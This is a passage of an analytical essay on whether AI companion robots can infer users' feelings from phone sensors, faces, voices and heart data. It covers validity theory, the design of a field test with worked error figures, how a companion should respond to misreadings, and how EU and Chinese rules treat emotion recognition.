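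The 6% reduction for negative feelings in the study by Zhu and colleagues deserves some weight because it is larger than chance would explain. It appeared when the model combined phone data with each person's typical ratings. Phone data without those ratings gave no real improvement, and neither did a model that used only past ratings. But the model with only past ratings used a different algorithm, so some of the gain may not come from the phone data. The researchers also tried 12 versions of the phone data and reported the one that did best on the test, which makes the result look a little better than it would on new data. The improvement for positive feelings was too small to distinguish from zero.

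Other studies point to a usable signal in some people. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* tested models on 50 depressed people whose data had not been used to train them. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions about momentary feelings and motivation, but beating chance is easier than beating a prediction based on the person's own average. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a one-year study, sensor data improved on a simple personal baseline for about three-quarters of participants, though the study had few participants and some improvements were very small. It also tracked the severity of depressive symptoms rather than momentary feelings. Sensors may be better suited to tracking symptoms, which can show up as weeks of poor sleep or staying at home.

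These studies used watches and phones, so they don't show how much calibration would improve the reading of faces. The webcam study by Cowen and colleagues suggests that it might help, since people's own faces revealed more about their feelings than the face of someone else from their country did. A companion that talks with its user every day might also gather much better evidence than a step counter.

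### When the user's own answers predict better than the sensors

The ratings a companion collects for calibration are useful in themselves. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 reports from 282 students in Korea, who carried their own phones and wore Fitbits for about a month. The researchers then tried to predict whether each student's later reports would be high or low for that student.

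They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen high moment above a randomly chosen low one. Guessing scores 0.5. Phone and watch data scored 0.61 for stress and 0.63 for valence. Averaging the student's own ratings from the previous 24 hours scored 0.72 for stress and 0.75 for valence. The researchers defined "high" separately for each student in this comparison, so the averages' better scores did not come only from identifying who was generally stressed.

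A companion that asked its user a few questions yesterday may therefore guess how they feel today better than one that has monitored their body and phone all day. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that sensors could still add something to the answers. Sensors could also detect a sudden change, which yesterday's answers can't predict. But a maker that advertises how well its device "gets to know you" should check how much of the improvement comes from the sensors and how much from the questions.

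### Whether one person's patterns hold still

Calibration assumes that a signal means much the same for one person on different occasions. Hoemann, Khan and colleagues tested this assumption for heart activity in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020). Participants wore sensors for eight hours a day on about 14 days. Whenever the time between heartbeats changed sharply while they were still, a phone prompted them to rate their valence and arousal and describe the feeling in their own words. An algorithm then sorted each person's moments into recurring patterns using six measures of heart activity, without using the reported feelings.

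The algorithm found 219 patterns in 46 people, three to eight per person. If the heart revealed emotions, each pattern should have come with its own feelings. But people used the same word for moments in different patterns, and different words for moments in the same pattern. One participant reported being tired, calm, uncomfortable and bored in all four of their patterns. The patterns had more to do with posture than with reported feelings. Valence differed significantly between patterns in only two of the 46 people, and arousal in four, about as many as chance would produce.

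This is a serious problem for a watch calibrated to its wearer's heart activity. The finding isn't quite conclusive, because the algorithm looked for the biggest differences, which could hide a smaller one that does follow feelings. A model trained on the wearer's own reports might find it. Barrett and her co-authors also describe the variation as "situated, not random", meaning it follows the needs of each situation. Their study is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because they recorded posture, activity and time of day but not, for example, who else was in the room.

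Even a pattern that holds in every situation could change over time. A user might start taking medication that slows the heart, grow a beard that hides the mouth, or begin a job that demands constant smiling. A system calibrated before such a change could then be wrong without any warning sign.

Evidence on this kind of drift is thin. In the Korean project, the best average AUROC was 0.60 when models predicted later reports from students whose earlier data they had been trained on. It fell to 0.57 for new students in the same year and to 0.54 for a group from another year. Zhang and colleagues caution that the groups also differed in members, devices and questionnaires, so the drop to 0.54 doesn't show that people's patterns had changed. Only 14 students took part in more than one year. Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*,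 followed 24 American students for up to a year, but the model with the best balance of accuracy and stability relied mostly on the student's identity. Fully personal models found patterns specific to individuals but weren't reliable.

A companion can handle drift by continuing to ask users how they feel, and Hoemann's experiment suggests a modest way to use a sensor for this. In the experiment, a change in heartbeat determined only when to ask, and the wearer reported the feeling. A companion could likewise ask "How are you doing?" after an unusual pulse or a sudden silence, and use the answers to check whether those signals are still related to this user's feelings.

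## The evidence needed before claiming to detect a user's emotion

When an AI companion asks users how they feel, its maker can use the answers to test whether the companion could have detected those feelings without asking. The test has to fit the maker's claim, because a result that supports one claim may provide no support for another. Psychologists call this the problem of validity and have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly for tests of intelligence and personality.

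### Validity as an argument

A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can easily check the new test by giving pupils both and comparing the scores. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) deals with harder cases, such as anxiety, for which no single criterion is fully adequate. In a hypothetical example from the paper, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would presumably sweat too. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense each student is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims.

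One correlation can't establish that a robot detects felt anger. The robot's anger scores should correlate with how angry users say they are, rise after events that infuriate most people, and stay low when the user merely has a headache.

An instrument can become better than the criterion people first used to check it, as the thermometer did in an example Cronbach and Meehl discuss. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more regular than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists worked out why heat makes mercury expand. A robot's reading might one day outrank a user's denial of anger in the same way, but the thermometer first had to agree with touch in ordinary cases. The evidence on faces, voices and heartbeats suggests that emotion detectors haven't reached that stage for anger.

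Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. Calling an emotion classifier "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying what its scores are taken to mean and how they will be used. The same scores could be a valid measure of how a voice sounds to students in Texas but not of how the speaker feels.

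Messick names two main ways an interpretation can fail. A measure can be too narrow, like an anger detector that picks up shouting but misses a cold silence. It can also respond to things unrelated to what it is meant to measure, such as makeup or a headache. These can make a test too easy as well as too hard. If a company tests a voice product on recordings of people answering "How do you feel?", the product may score well because the speakers say what they feel.

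The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own support. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the scheme to tests of how well people use AI. For the scowling user, the steps would be:

1. Scoring. The camera's frames become an anger score of, say, 0.8. This step fails if the software takes heavy eyebrows for a scowl.
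2. Generalisation. The score would be much the same from another frame, another chair or in evening light.
3. Extrapolation. A high score means that this user, at home, is angry.
4. Decision. Because the user is angry, the robot should say "You seem angry. Do you want to talk about it?"

Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for a gap in another. A benchmark score of 90% is evidence mostly for scoring and generalisation, and if observers supplied the labels, it provides almost no evidence for extrapolation. Even a perfect anger detector wouldn't settle the decision, because some angry people don't want to talk about their anger.

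AI researchers have begun to apply this theory to their own tests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a team of 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, so benchmarks for faces and voices might be better or worse.

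Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks of the same ability rank models alike. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same ability. The rankings from one well-known test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In some cases, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, made two benchmarks agree more than sharing a subject did. An AI companion's scores for "anger" and "fear" could likewise fail to measure separate emotions if both rise whenever the user gets louder.

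*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim their AI systems make about people. The institution would state the claim, supply the evidence and explain its limits. If the evidence fell short, it would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. The paper mainly concerns decisions such as hiring, where more is at stake than in a chat with a robot, but the procedure would also suit a claim like "You seem angry".

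They also give an example of a sound inference: detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors have defined the disease, and it visibly damages the retina, so there is good reason to expect a photograph to show it. Anger detection lacks that basis because researchers still disagree about whether anger produces a characteristic physical sign. The maker of an anger detector doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it does need better data to make up for the missing theory.

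### What would support or refute each claim

The four claims need different evidence, and only claims 3 and 4 require anyone to ask users how they feel.

| Claim | Evidence the maker needs | Results that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Movements or sounds | Close agreement with trained coders on recordings from ordinary homes, including dim rooms and many kinds of faces and voices | The software misses scowls that coders see, or finds them in eyebrow shape or makeup |
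| 2. Perceived emotion | Agreement with a new panel from a named population, on clips that nobody removed for being ambiguous | The system predicts the panel's answers no better than the most common label does |
| 3. Felt valence or arousal | Estimates that follow each user's own ratings of the same moments, and come closer to them than the user's average does | The estimates separate cheerful users from gloomy ones but miss one user's ups and downs |
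| 4. A felt emotion category | Agreement with users' own answers about which emotion they felt, and proof that the system can tell it from similar emotions | The system reports anger about as often when users are anxious as when they are angry |

Makers are most likely to overlook the last row. Suppose users report 100 moments of anger, 100 of anxiety and 100 of calm. The robot reports anger in 70 of the angry moments, 62 of the anxious ones and 4 of the calm ones. A company that compared only anger with calm would see 70 against 4 and claim that the robot detects anger very well. But the robot reports anger almost as often when users are anxious, so it is detecting something more like distress. That could be valuable, and the maker could honestly have the robot say "You seem upset", but "You seem angry" would be a guess.

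Desai and colleagues based their approach on a 1959 design in which researchers measure several qualities by several methods and compare all the correlations. A test of a companion robot could measure anger and anxiety using both the robot's scores and the user's reports. The robot's anger score should correlate more closely with reported anger than with reported anxiety. If the robot's two scores mostly correlate with each other, they probably reflect something about the software, such as its response to loudness. Some overlap is expected, because people are often angry and anxious at once.

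### A field test for felt emotion

Laboratory tests can't settle claims 3 and 4, because both are about what users feel at home. The system has to be tested there, with people whose data the developers never used to train or adjust it. If the maker advertises that the product gets to know its owner, the maker should follow these users from the first day and report results for the first week and the third month separately.

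Prompts asking users what they feel should arrive at random times. If the robot asks only after it detects a scowl, its maker will learn how often scowling users are angry, but not how often users are angry without scowling. Users would also soon work out that a prompt meant the robot had detected a scowl. The maker should also compare the robot's readings when users ignore a prompt with its readings when they answer. If the robot reports anger twice as often when prompts are ignored, the answered prompts are probably an unrepresentative sample.

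Users must report how they feel before they see the robot's estimate. Someone who has just heard "You seem angry" may agree to be polite, or may start to wonder whether they are. The robot must also record its estimate before the user answers, using only what happened before the user was asked. Koch and colleagues asked students to rate their feelings and then describe them aloud. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, a field study of phone users, had participants end each survey by recording a message about their emotional state. Both designs are reasonable for studying how people talk about feelings, but in a product test, such recordings would reveal most of what the system is supposed to detect.

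A companion's maker could use the questionnaire from that field study. People answered it ten times a day for two weeks, reporting their valence, arousal, anger, anxiety, sadness, stress and happiness. This covers claims 3 and 4 and lets researchers check whether "anger" is really anxiety. A maker might add tiredness and pain, because both can make people scowl. The schedule gives 140 answers per person. If people are angry 5% of the time, only about seven of those answers will report anger, so the test needs many users.

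People will accept being filmed for at least a short study. In *Identification of suicidal ideation in major depressive disorder*, participants recorded video and audio of themselves four times a day for a week, describing their mood and what they had been doing. Testing a companion robot is more intrusive because it requires recording people when they aren't addressing the camera. Some may behave differently at first because of this, but a few weeks would give them time to get used to the robot.

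The robot's estimates then have to be more accurate than three simpler ones. The first is the user's own average, calculated only from earlier answers. The second is based on the time of day. Many people may be reliably crosser at six in the evening, and a system with a clock could learn this pattern, making the camera seem more useful than it is. The third comes from a language model that receives only the transcript.

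### Five hundred moments

Suppose users report anger in 25 of the 500 moments in a test. The robot detects 18 of these and raises 40 false alarms. The table compares it with three rivals, whose figures are also invented.

| Method | Angry moments detected, out of 25 | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not angry" | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | No alarms |
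| "Angry" in the early evening on weekdays | 8 | 52 | 86.2% | 13% |
| Words alone | 15 | 20 | 94.0% | 43% |
| Face, voice and words | 18 | 40 | 90.6% | 31% |

The robot gives the right answer in 453 of the 500 moments, so its maker could advertise 90.6% accuracy, but a robot that always answered "not angry" would score higher. The user hears only the 58 alarms, and 18 of them are right.

The robot's alarms do carry some information about anger. It detects 72% of the angry moments and raises no alarm in 92% of the others, and an alarm raises the chance of anger from 5% to 31%. But most of this information comes from the user's words. If the full system raises the same alarms as the words alone plus 23 more, three of the extra alarms (13%) are right, which is no better than predicting anger from the clock. A fair test would also let both versions raise the same number of alarms, because a system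 can always detect more anger by raising alarms more readily.

The false alarms occur in 8% of moments. A product that checks hourly over 16 waking hours would give the user a little over one false alarm a day, and one that checks every minute would give about 77. A maker should therefore publish false alarms per day based on how often its product checks.

Twenty-five angry moments are also too few for a firm result. By a standard calculation, the robot's true detection rate could be from about 52% to 86%, and the share of its alarms that are correct from 21% to 44%. The uncertainty would be greater if most of those moments came from two or three users.

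### Probabilities and the option to say nothing

A system that gives probabilities is well calibrated if its stated chances come true at the stated rate. When it puts the chance of anger at 30%, users should report anger about 30% of the time. The Brier score is a common way to judge such estimates:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of anger, and y is 1 if the user reports anger and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Always stating 5% would score 0.0475 in the example. If the robot states 100% when it raises an alarm and 0% when it doesn't, it scores 0.094, about twice as bad as always stating 5%. If it instead states 31% when it raises an alarm and 1.6% when it doesn't, it scores 0.039, about 19% better than always stating 5%. The alarms are the same in both cases, and the score improves only because the stated probabilities account for how often the alarms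 are wrong. In a real test, the developers would have to set the two percentages from users' earlier answers, not from observers' labels.

The robot should also be able to abstain. Suppose it speaks only on its 20 highest-confidence alarms, and 13 of them are right. Then 65% of its alarms are right, but it detects only 13 of the 25 angry moments. This may suit a companion, which can stay quiet or ask an open question the rest of the time. The maker then has to report how often the robot abstains as well as how often it is right. If the robot spoke only when the user had said something like "I'm furious", it could have an excellent record, but that record would not show that the camera can detect anger.

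### Different users and repeated answers

An average over all users can hide a failure for some of them. Suppose alarms are right 35% of the time for most people but only 10% for one user in 20. If everyone gets the same number of alarms, the overall figure is still about 34%. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, and a stroke can paralyse one side of the face. Some autistic people may use their faces and voices in ways that a model trained on other people would misread. Age matters too, and so does culture. The American model, for example, failed on Japanese viewers.

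The maker of an AI companion needs separate results by culture, age, disability and neurotype (roughly, whether someone is autistic, has ADHD or differs in a similar way), with enough people in each group for the results to be reliable. To observe 100 angry moments in a group whose members are angry 5% of the time, it needs about 2,000 answers, for example 50 from each of 40 people. Collecting that many is feasible for large groups but hard for rare conditions. If the maker can't recruit enough people from a group, it can say that it hasn't tested the product for that group.

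Existing studies cover a narrow range of people. Koch and colleagues' speakers were young English-speaking adults in the United States, and Li and colleagues recorded undergraduates at one private American university. Neither study provides much evidence about the children and older adults to whom UBTECH plans to donate robots.

Users' own answers also vary, and the test should measure by how much. The maker can repeat some questions a few minutes later, in a different order, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of answers. If the inconsistencies are random, the highest correlation any system can reach with users' answers is the square root of that figure. If the repeated answers correlate at 0.64, a perfect system would reach only 0.8, and 0.4 would be half the maximum. Some of the disagreement will reflect real changes in mood, which can happen within minutes.

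This ceiling helps engineers judge how much room there is for improvement. It shouldn't replace the plain figure in advertising, because users who aren't angry aren't helped by knowing that their questionnaire answers are slightly inconsistent. Repeating questions can't reveal errors that people make consistently, such as never admitting to anger.

### Fixing the pass mark

A company should publish its claim, its planned analysis and the pass mark before the test begins, preferably with an outside body that can date the document. If it looks at the data first, it can nearly always find something to advertise. It can drop the first week, switch its claim from anger to irritation, or choose the measure on which it did best. Zhu and colleagues reported that they had tried 12 versions of their phone data, but a company selling a product might not disclose this.

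No single pass mark suits every claim. For claim 3, a maker might promise that its estimates of pleasantness will be at least 10% closer to users' ratings than those of the best of the three rivals, with a margin of error around the improvement that excludes zero. The 10% is a judgement about what users would notice. Predictions from Hammelrath and colleagues' watch and phone data would fail, because they improved on known users' averages by less than 1%.

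For claim 4, the standard the robot must meet depends on what it does with the reading. If a wrong "You seem angry" does as much harm as a right one does good, the robot in the example fails, because only 31% of its alarms are right. It might still pass if an alarm only makes it hold back a joke. In the terms used by Mukundan and colleagues, the evidence would permit the second use but not the first.

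The result also won't stay valid indefinitely. Messick called validation a continuing process because the meaning of a score can change with the people and the setting. A companion's scores can change meaning as soon as its maker installs a new model. If users agreed to it, the maker can run the new model on recordings from the old test and find obvious failures within hours. But a new model may also talk differently, which may change what users frown or sigh at, so a smaller field test should follow. Developers who keep reusing the same recordings will also start to fit the system to them.

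### The parts researchers have already carried out

Koch and colleagues' study of students comes closest to this design, because it tested models against new people's self-reports from daily life. They also found that errors generally shrank as people spoke for longer, up to about 30 seconds, which suggests that a companion should wait for more than a word or two. But their main results don't show how well the models track changes within one person, how well calibrated the models are, or how many false alarms a user would get. The researchers recommend personalised models as a next step, and careful validation for each population and use.

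Other studies supply some of the missing evidence. Li and colleagues looked at changes within each student, but reported associations rather than predictions for new students. Hammelrath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues made the comparison with each person's own average, but not for faces or voices. Nobody seems to have combined this evidence for a companion with a camera, or published how many false alarms it raises per day for a named emotion. There is also very little evidence for disabled and autistic users.

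Researchers who study AI companions still tend to ask users how they feel. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, used frequent emoji mood reports and a depression questionnaire given at the start, after one week and after two. Its stated reasons are that people express emotions only weakly in text and that automatic classifiers are still too limited to track emotions closely over time. These companions used only text, so the choice isn't direct evidence against detecting emotion with cameras.

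### Whether this is too much to ask of a cheap robot

A maker could reply that a robot isn't a medical device, that an owner can skip the song if the robot plays the wrong one, and that a field test with hundreds of people would cost more than many small companies earn.

Validity theorists disagree about whether the consequences of using a test are part of its validity. Messick says they are, so a maker could argue that harmless uses need less evidence. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that theorists have used one word for two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people say it means and whether they should use it in a certain way. On Cizek's view, low stakes can justify using a poor anger detector to choose songs, but they can't justify claiming that it detects anger. Cizek's distinction seems more useful here because the maker's claim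 is about what the score means. Messick would probably have agreed in this case, since his account also requires evidence for a score's interpretation.

The maker can also reduce the evidence it needs by claiming less. If the panda robot An'an played nostalgic music to a care-home resident who had sat still for an hour, its maker would need to support only claim 1, that the robot can tell when someone is sitting still. "You've gone quiet" needs far less evidence than "You seem sad", and the user may find it less irritating. A company that wants to print "detects more than 20 emotional states" on the box would need much more evidence.

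A company of any size could afford to collect this evidence. If 200 users answered five prompts a day for two weeks, they would provide 14,000 answers, about 700 of which would report anger if the base rate were 5%. Zhang and colleagues collected nearly four times as many answers from students in Korea.

The objection is partly right, though. A maker whose robot only adjusts its music shouldn't have to repeat the full field test after every small update. A rough estimate of false alarms would be enough. The maker could also sell the feature as an experiment, tell buyers that it often guesses wrong, and leave it off until they choose to try it.

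### Whether people do any better

One objection is that friends often misjudge each other's feelings and are not required to measure their accuracy with a Brier score. The evidence supports this objection. Barrett and colleagues concluded in 2019 that human observers don't infer emotions from facial movements reliably or specifically enough either. In El-Tawil and colleagues' study, listeners' ratings of arousal did not match the speakers' own ratings at all. Language models came closer than human readers to what people said their own posts expressed. A robot whose alarms are right 31% of the time might well do better than a stranger watching the same video.

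Being as accurate as a stranger isn't enough. If the robot and the stranger are both wrong about two-thirds of the time when they think someone is angry, neither has good grounds for saying so, and most strangers keep the thought to themselves. The robot also has many more chances to be wrong than a friend does, because it checks the user's face 960 times a day and records the results. A friend who guesses wrong usually finds out right away, but the robot may keep using a stored label for weeks.

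The evidence needed depends largely on which people the robot has to match at recognizing emotion. Researchers can conveniently compare it with strangers who watch a four-second clip, but buyers would probably compare it with a partner or an old friend. Someone who has known the user for ten years can tell a scowl over a tax form from one that means something is wrong, and knows about events that could affect the user's mood, such as a cancelled holiday.

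The field test should therefore include a human comparison alongside the three other rivals. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed included one. At a sample of the random prompts, a stranger could watch the same recording as the robot and estimate what the user feels. Someone who lives with the user could also make an estimate, without discussing it first. If the robot and the stranger both fail while the housemate succeeds, the missing information is probably in the user's history or the day's events, which a better camera won't capture. If all three fail, the recordings may contain too little information, or the user's answers may be too inconsistent for anyone to predict. If the robot did as well as the housemate, its maker could advertise that impressive result.

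## When a companion acts on a wrong reading, and what the law requires

Few AI companions are likely to judge their users' feelings as well as a housemate does, so makers have to plan for frequent misreadings. How much error is tolerable depends on what the companion does with a reading.

### One missed case and one false alarm

Suppose one user has felt hopeless for days but says "Fine" with a relaxed face, and the robot's estimate is "calm". Another user has a headache and scowls, and the robot's estimate is "severe distress".

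If the robot only softens its replies, neither error matters much. The desperate user hears an unwelcome joke, and the user with the headache gets a slightly gentler conversation than necessary, which they may like.

If the robot tells users what they feel, they hear its errors. "You seem relaxed tonight" could leave the desperate user feeling more alone. The user with the headache has to correct a machine about their own mood, which is annoying, but they can do it immediately.

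If the robot keeps a mood history, its errors stay on record after the conversation ends. The robot records the desperate user's worst week as calm, and a doctor who later reads the history could take it as evidence that the user was well. It records the headache as severe distress and may bring up that distress days later. If the robot in the 500-moment example checked once an hour, 16 hours a day, it would log anger about 56 times a month, and about 38 of those entries would be wrong. A maker can avoid most of these errors by storing what happened ("scowled at 6.40 pm") or the user's own answer instead of an inferred feeling.

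A crisis response, such as giving a helpline number or contacting a relative, has much higher stakes. The desperate user could die if the companion misses their despair. A false alarm would leave the user with the headache facing a baffling question or having to reassure a worried relative.

Under the rule for acting on a weak cue, a response is justified only if the probability that the reading is right is at least H / (H + B), where H is the harm the response does if the reading is wrong and B is its benefit if the reading is right. The user loses that benefit when the companion misses a case. The table's values are invented, and only their relative sizes within a row matter.

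| Response | Harm if wrong (H) | Benefit if right (B) | Lowest probability worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soften a reply | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Tell users what they feel | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Log the feeling | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Offer a helpline number | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Contact a relative | 10 | 200 | 5% |

Other people would choose different values, but any plausible choice gives a crisis response a much lower threshold than a remark about someone's mood. Even a low threshold can be hard to meet, because acute danger is rare. Suppose a companion has a million users, and 100 of them are in acute danger on a given day. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 90 people in danger and about 50,000 who aren't. Only one alarm in about 560 would be right, which is too few to justify even the helpline message. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, about 8%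 of the alarms would be right, which is enough to justify either response.

Even then, the company would contact the families of 11 people who were in no danger for every one who was. Some of those 11 would probably stop confiding in the companion, which would make any later crisis harder to detect. It makes more sense for the companion to ask first, "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" The user with the headache can answer in a few seconds. But if the companion asks only after an alarm, it won't ask a desperate user whom the detector missed.

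### When the label changes the answer

A spoken label can also change what users report afterwards, so a field test has to ask them what they feel before the robot speaks. Users might agree out of politeness, or assume that the sensors had picked up something they had missed. Barrett's theory suggests that people make sense of a thumping chest with whatever concepts come to mind, so they might use the one the robot has just supplied. The remark could also make them angry.

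Any of these would contaminate a later test of the robot's accuracy. Suppose the robot tells 100 users that they seem angry and is right about 31 of them. If a third of the other 69 accept its reading, 54 users will report anger, and the robot will appear to be 54% accurate instead of 31%. If the maker trains the next model on those answers, it will learn to repeat the mistakes.

Inoshita warns that emotion labels can reach people before they have understood their own feelings, and can sometimes replace their own understanding. The warning draws on philosophical work about how classifying people changes them, and Inoshita doesn't test it. A 1966 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Valins makes it plausible. He showed men photographs of women while playing sounds that the men took for their own heartbeats. The men rated a woman as more attractive if the false heartbeat had changed during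 her photograph. But the experiment measured attraction, and a false heartbeat differs from a robot's statement, so we can't infer from the result how far "You seem angry" would shift reports of anger.

A maker could test whether the robot's remarks change what users report feeling. Each time the robot detects anger, it could be set to say so at random either before or after the user reports a feeling. If 54% of users report anger when the robot speaks first and 31% when it speaks second, hearing the remark first accounts for the difference.

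### Whether users should have the final say

Inoshita's argument for giving users the final say over what their emotions mean starts from the limits of measurement. It has four steps:

1. For the purposes of measurement, the meaning of an expression is how a whole population of annotators would divide over its label, given fixed instructions and a fixed context.
2. Some of that division remains however many annotators take part, and a confident label doesn't capture it. If 40% would choose "confused", 40% "disappointed" and 20% "neutral", even the best single label disagrees with 60% of them.
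3. Nobody should treat an instrument's output as the authoritative answer about something it can't measure. A scale marked in grams can't settle a difference of half a gram.
4. Someone still has to decide what the emotion means. The person who has it knows the context, their own history and their goals best, and other people's mistakes can distort how that person understands themselves. The decision should therefore be theirs.

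In practice, Inoshita wants companies to disclose which emotion a device has inferred and how confidently, and to let users correct or reject it.

Inoshita argues that users have authority about their own emotions because they have access to the context and take responsibility for what they make of it. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that Barrett's theory undermines users' reports as well as machines' readings. If people construct their emotions, there may be no fixed inner fact for them to report, but Inoshita's account doesn't require them to observe one without error.

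The third step is less secure. Neither the system nor the user can recover how observers would divide. When observers all agree, Inoshita allows the system some limited authority, even though they may all have mistaken a headache for anger. The fourth step supports the user better, because the user knows about the headache and this step doesn't need the statistics.

Inoshita proposes that the user's interpretation should be the final reference point when a device intervenes. In a crisis, applying this strictly would let a desperate user stop any offer of help by saying "I'm fine." It seems wiser to let users decide what the record says about their feelings, but still allow the companion to mention a helpline if they deny being distressed.

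### The European Union limits inference from the body

*Recital 18*, part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes an emotion recognition system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Such data comes from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include a person's face, voice or pulse.

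The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. A robot that only registers a scowl is outside the definition, as is one that says "You look as if you're in pain." A robot that infers anger from the same scowl and says "You seem angry" falls within it.

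A companion that infers anger from the content of typed messages also falls outside the rule, because typed words aren't biometric data. A voice companion that uses only a transcript is harder to classify, because the words come from a voice but aren't a physical characteristic of the speaker.

The Act therefore regulates the sound of a voice more strictly than words, even though words revealed more about how speakers felt in the studies of students' spoken diaries and of monologues. The Act's explanatory text helps explain why. In the European Commission's *Recital 44*, lawmakers express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. The longer extract in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems* lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are three of the four criteria that Barrett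 and colleagues set out in 2019. The recital also mentions discrimination, the imbalance of power at work and in education, and intrusiveness. Users choose to send typed messages, although these can be revealing too.

The scientific doubts would be a weaker reason to restrict emotion recognition if the technology improved. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, notes that the Act's reasons mainly concern technical unreliability and the handling of data, and argues that emotion recognition that fully worked would bring further harms. If a robot passed a proper field test, lawmakers who still wanted to restrict it would need to point to harms of that kind.

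Biometric Update's *EPIC* reports that the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, with limited exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover a companion that someone uses at home for company. But a school could not normally use a robot like An'an to detect frustration in pupils' faces, and an employer could not normally give staff a companion that infers their moods from their voices. A care home is also a workplace, so a robot there would presumably have to avoid inferring the staff's emotions.

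This ban probably doesn't cover inferences from text alone. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, the American privacy group EPIC (2024) describes the ban as covering inferences based on biometric data. On that reading, a workplace chatbot that guessed employees' moods from their messages would fall outside the ban, though data protection law would still apply.

**The duty to inform.** The legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that deployers must tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. Deployers don't have to say how often it is wrong. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system, other than for private purposes. For a robot in someone's living room, this is presumably the company that runs the service, and in a care home it would be the home's operator. A text-only companion has the more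 basic duty of making clear that the user is talking to an AI.

The Act's *Annex III* lists systems "intended to be used for emotion recognition" as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

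Companions that infer emotions from faces, voices or pulses appear to belong on the list of high-risk systems annexed to the EU AI Act. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, Germany's consumer advocacy federation, argued for this in *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), and the list's wording supports its position. The Act allows some exemptions, but the Commission's draft guidelines interpret them narrowly, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

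A system's intended use includes what its maker promises in advertising. If UBTECH sold its robot in Europe with its claim about "more than 20 fine-grained emotional states", it could hardly deny that the robot was for emotion recognition. A maker that claimed only to detect pauses and movements would have a better case for staying off the list. The Act also leaves an important gap by requiring makers to state accuracy without specifying whether to measure it against observers' judgments or users' own reports.

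### China requires companions to identify risks

Chinese regulators wrote rules specifically for human-like AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction. The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. Providers would also have had to hand the conversation to a human if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm.

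The final Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, do not contain either requirement in those words. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must instead promptly identify safety risks that users face, while protecting their privacy. If a provider discovers that a user's mood is swinging to extremes, the service must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows a life-threatening state, such as carrying out self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

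Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) summarises this as a duty to "detect emotional distress". This is fair, because a provider can't respond to an extreme mood without detecting it. But the duty to calm users applies only once the provider has discovered the mood, and the Measures don't specify how thoroughly it has to check. They also set no limit on missed cases or false alarms.

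Regulators could still ask about errors. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the service identifies users in extreme states.

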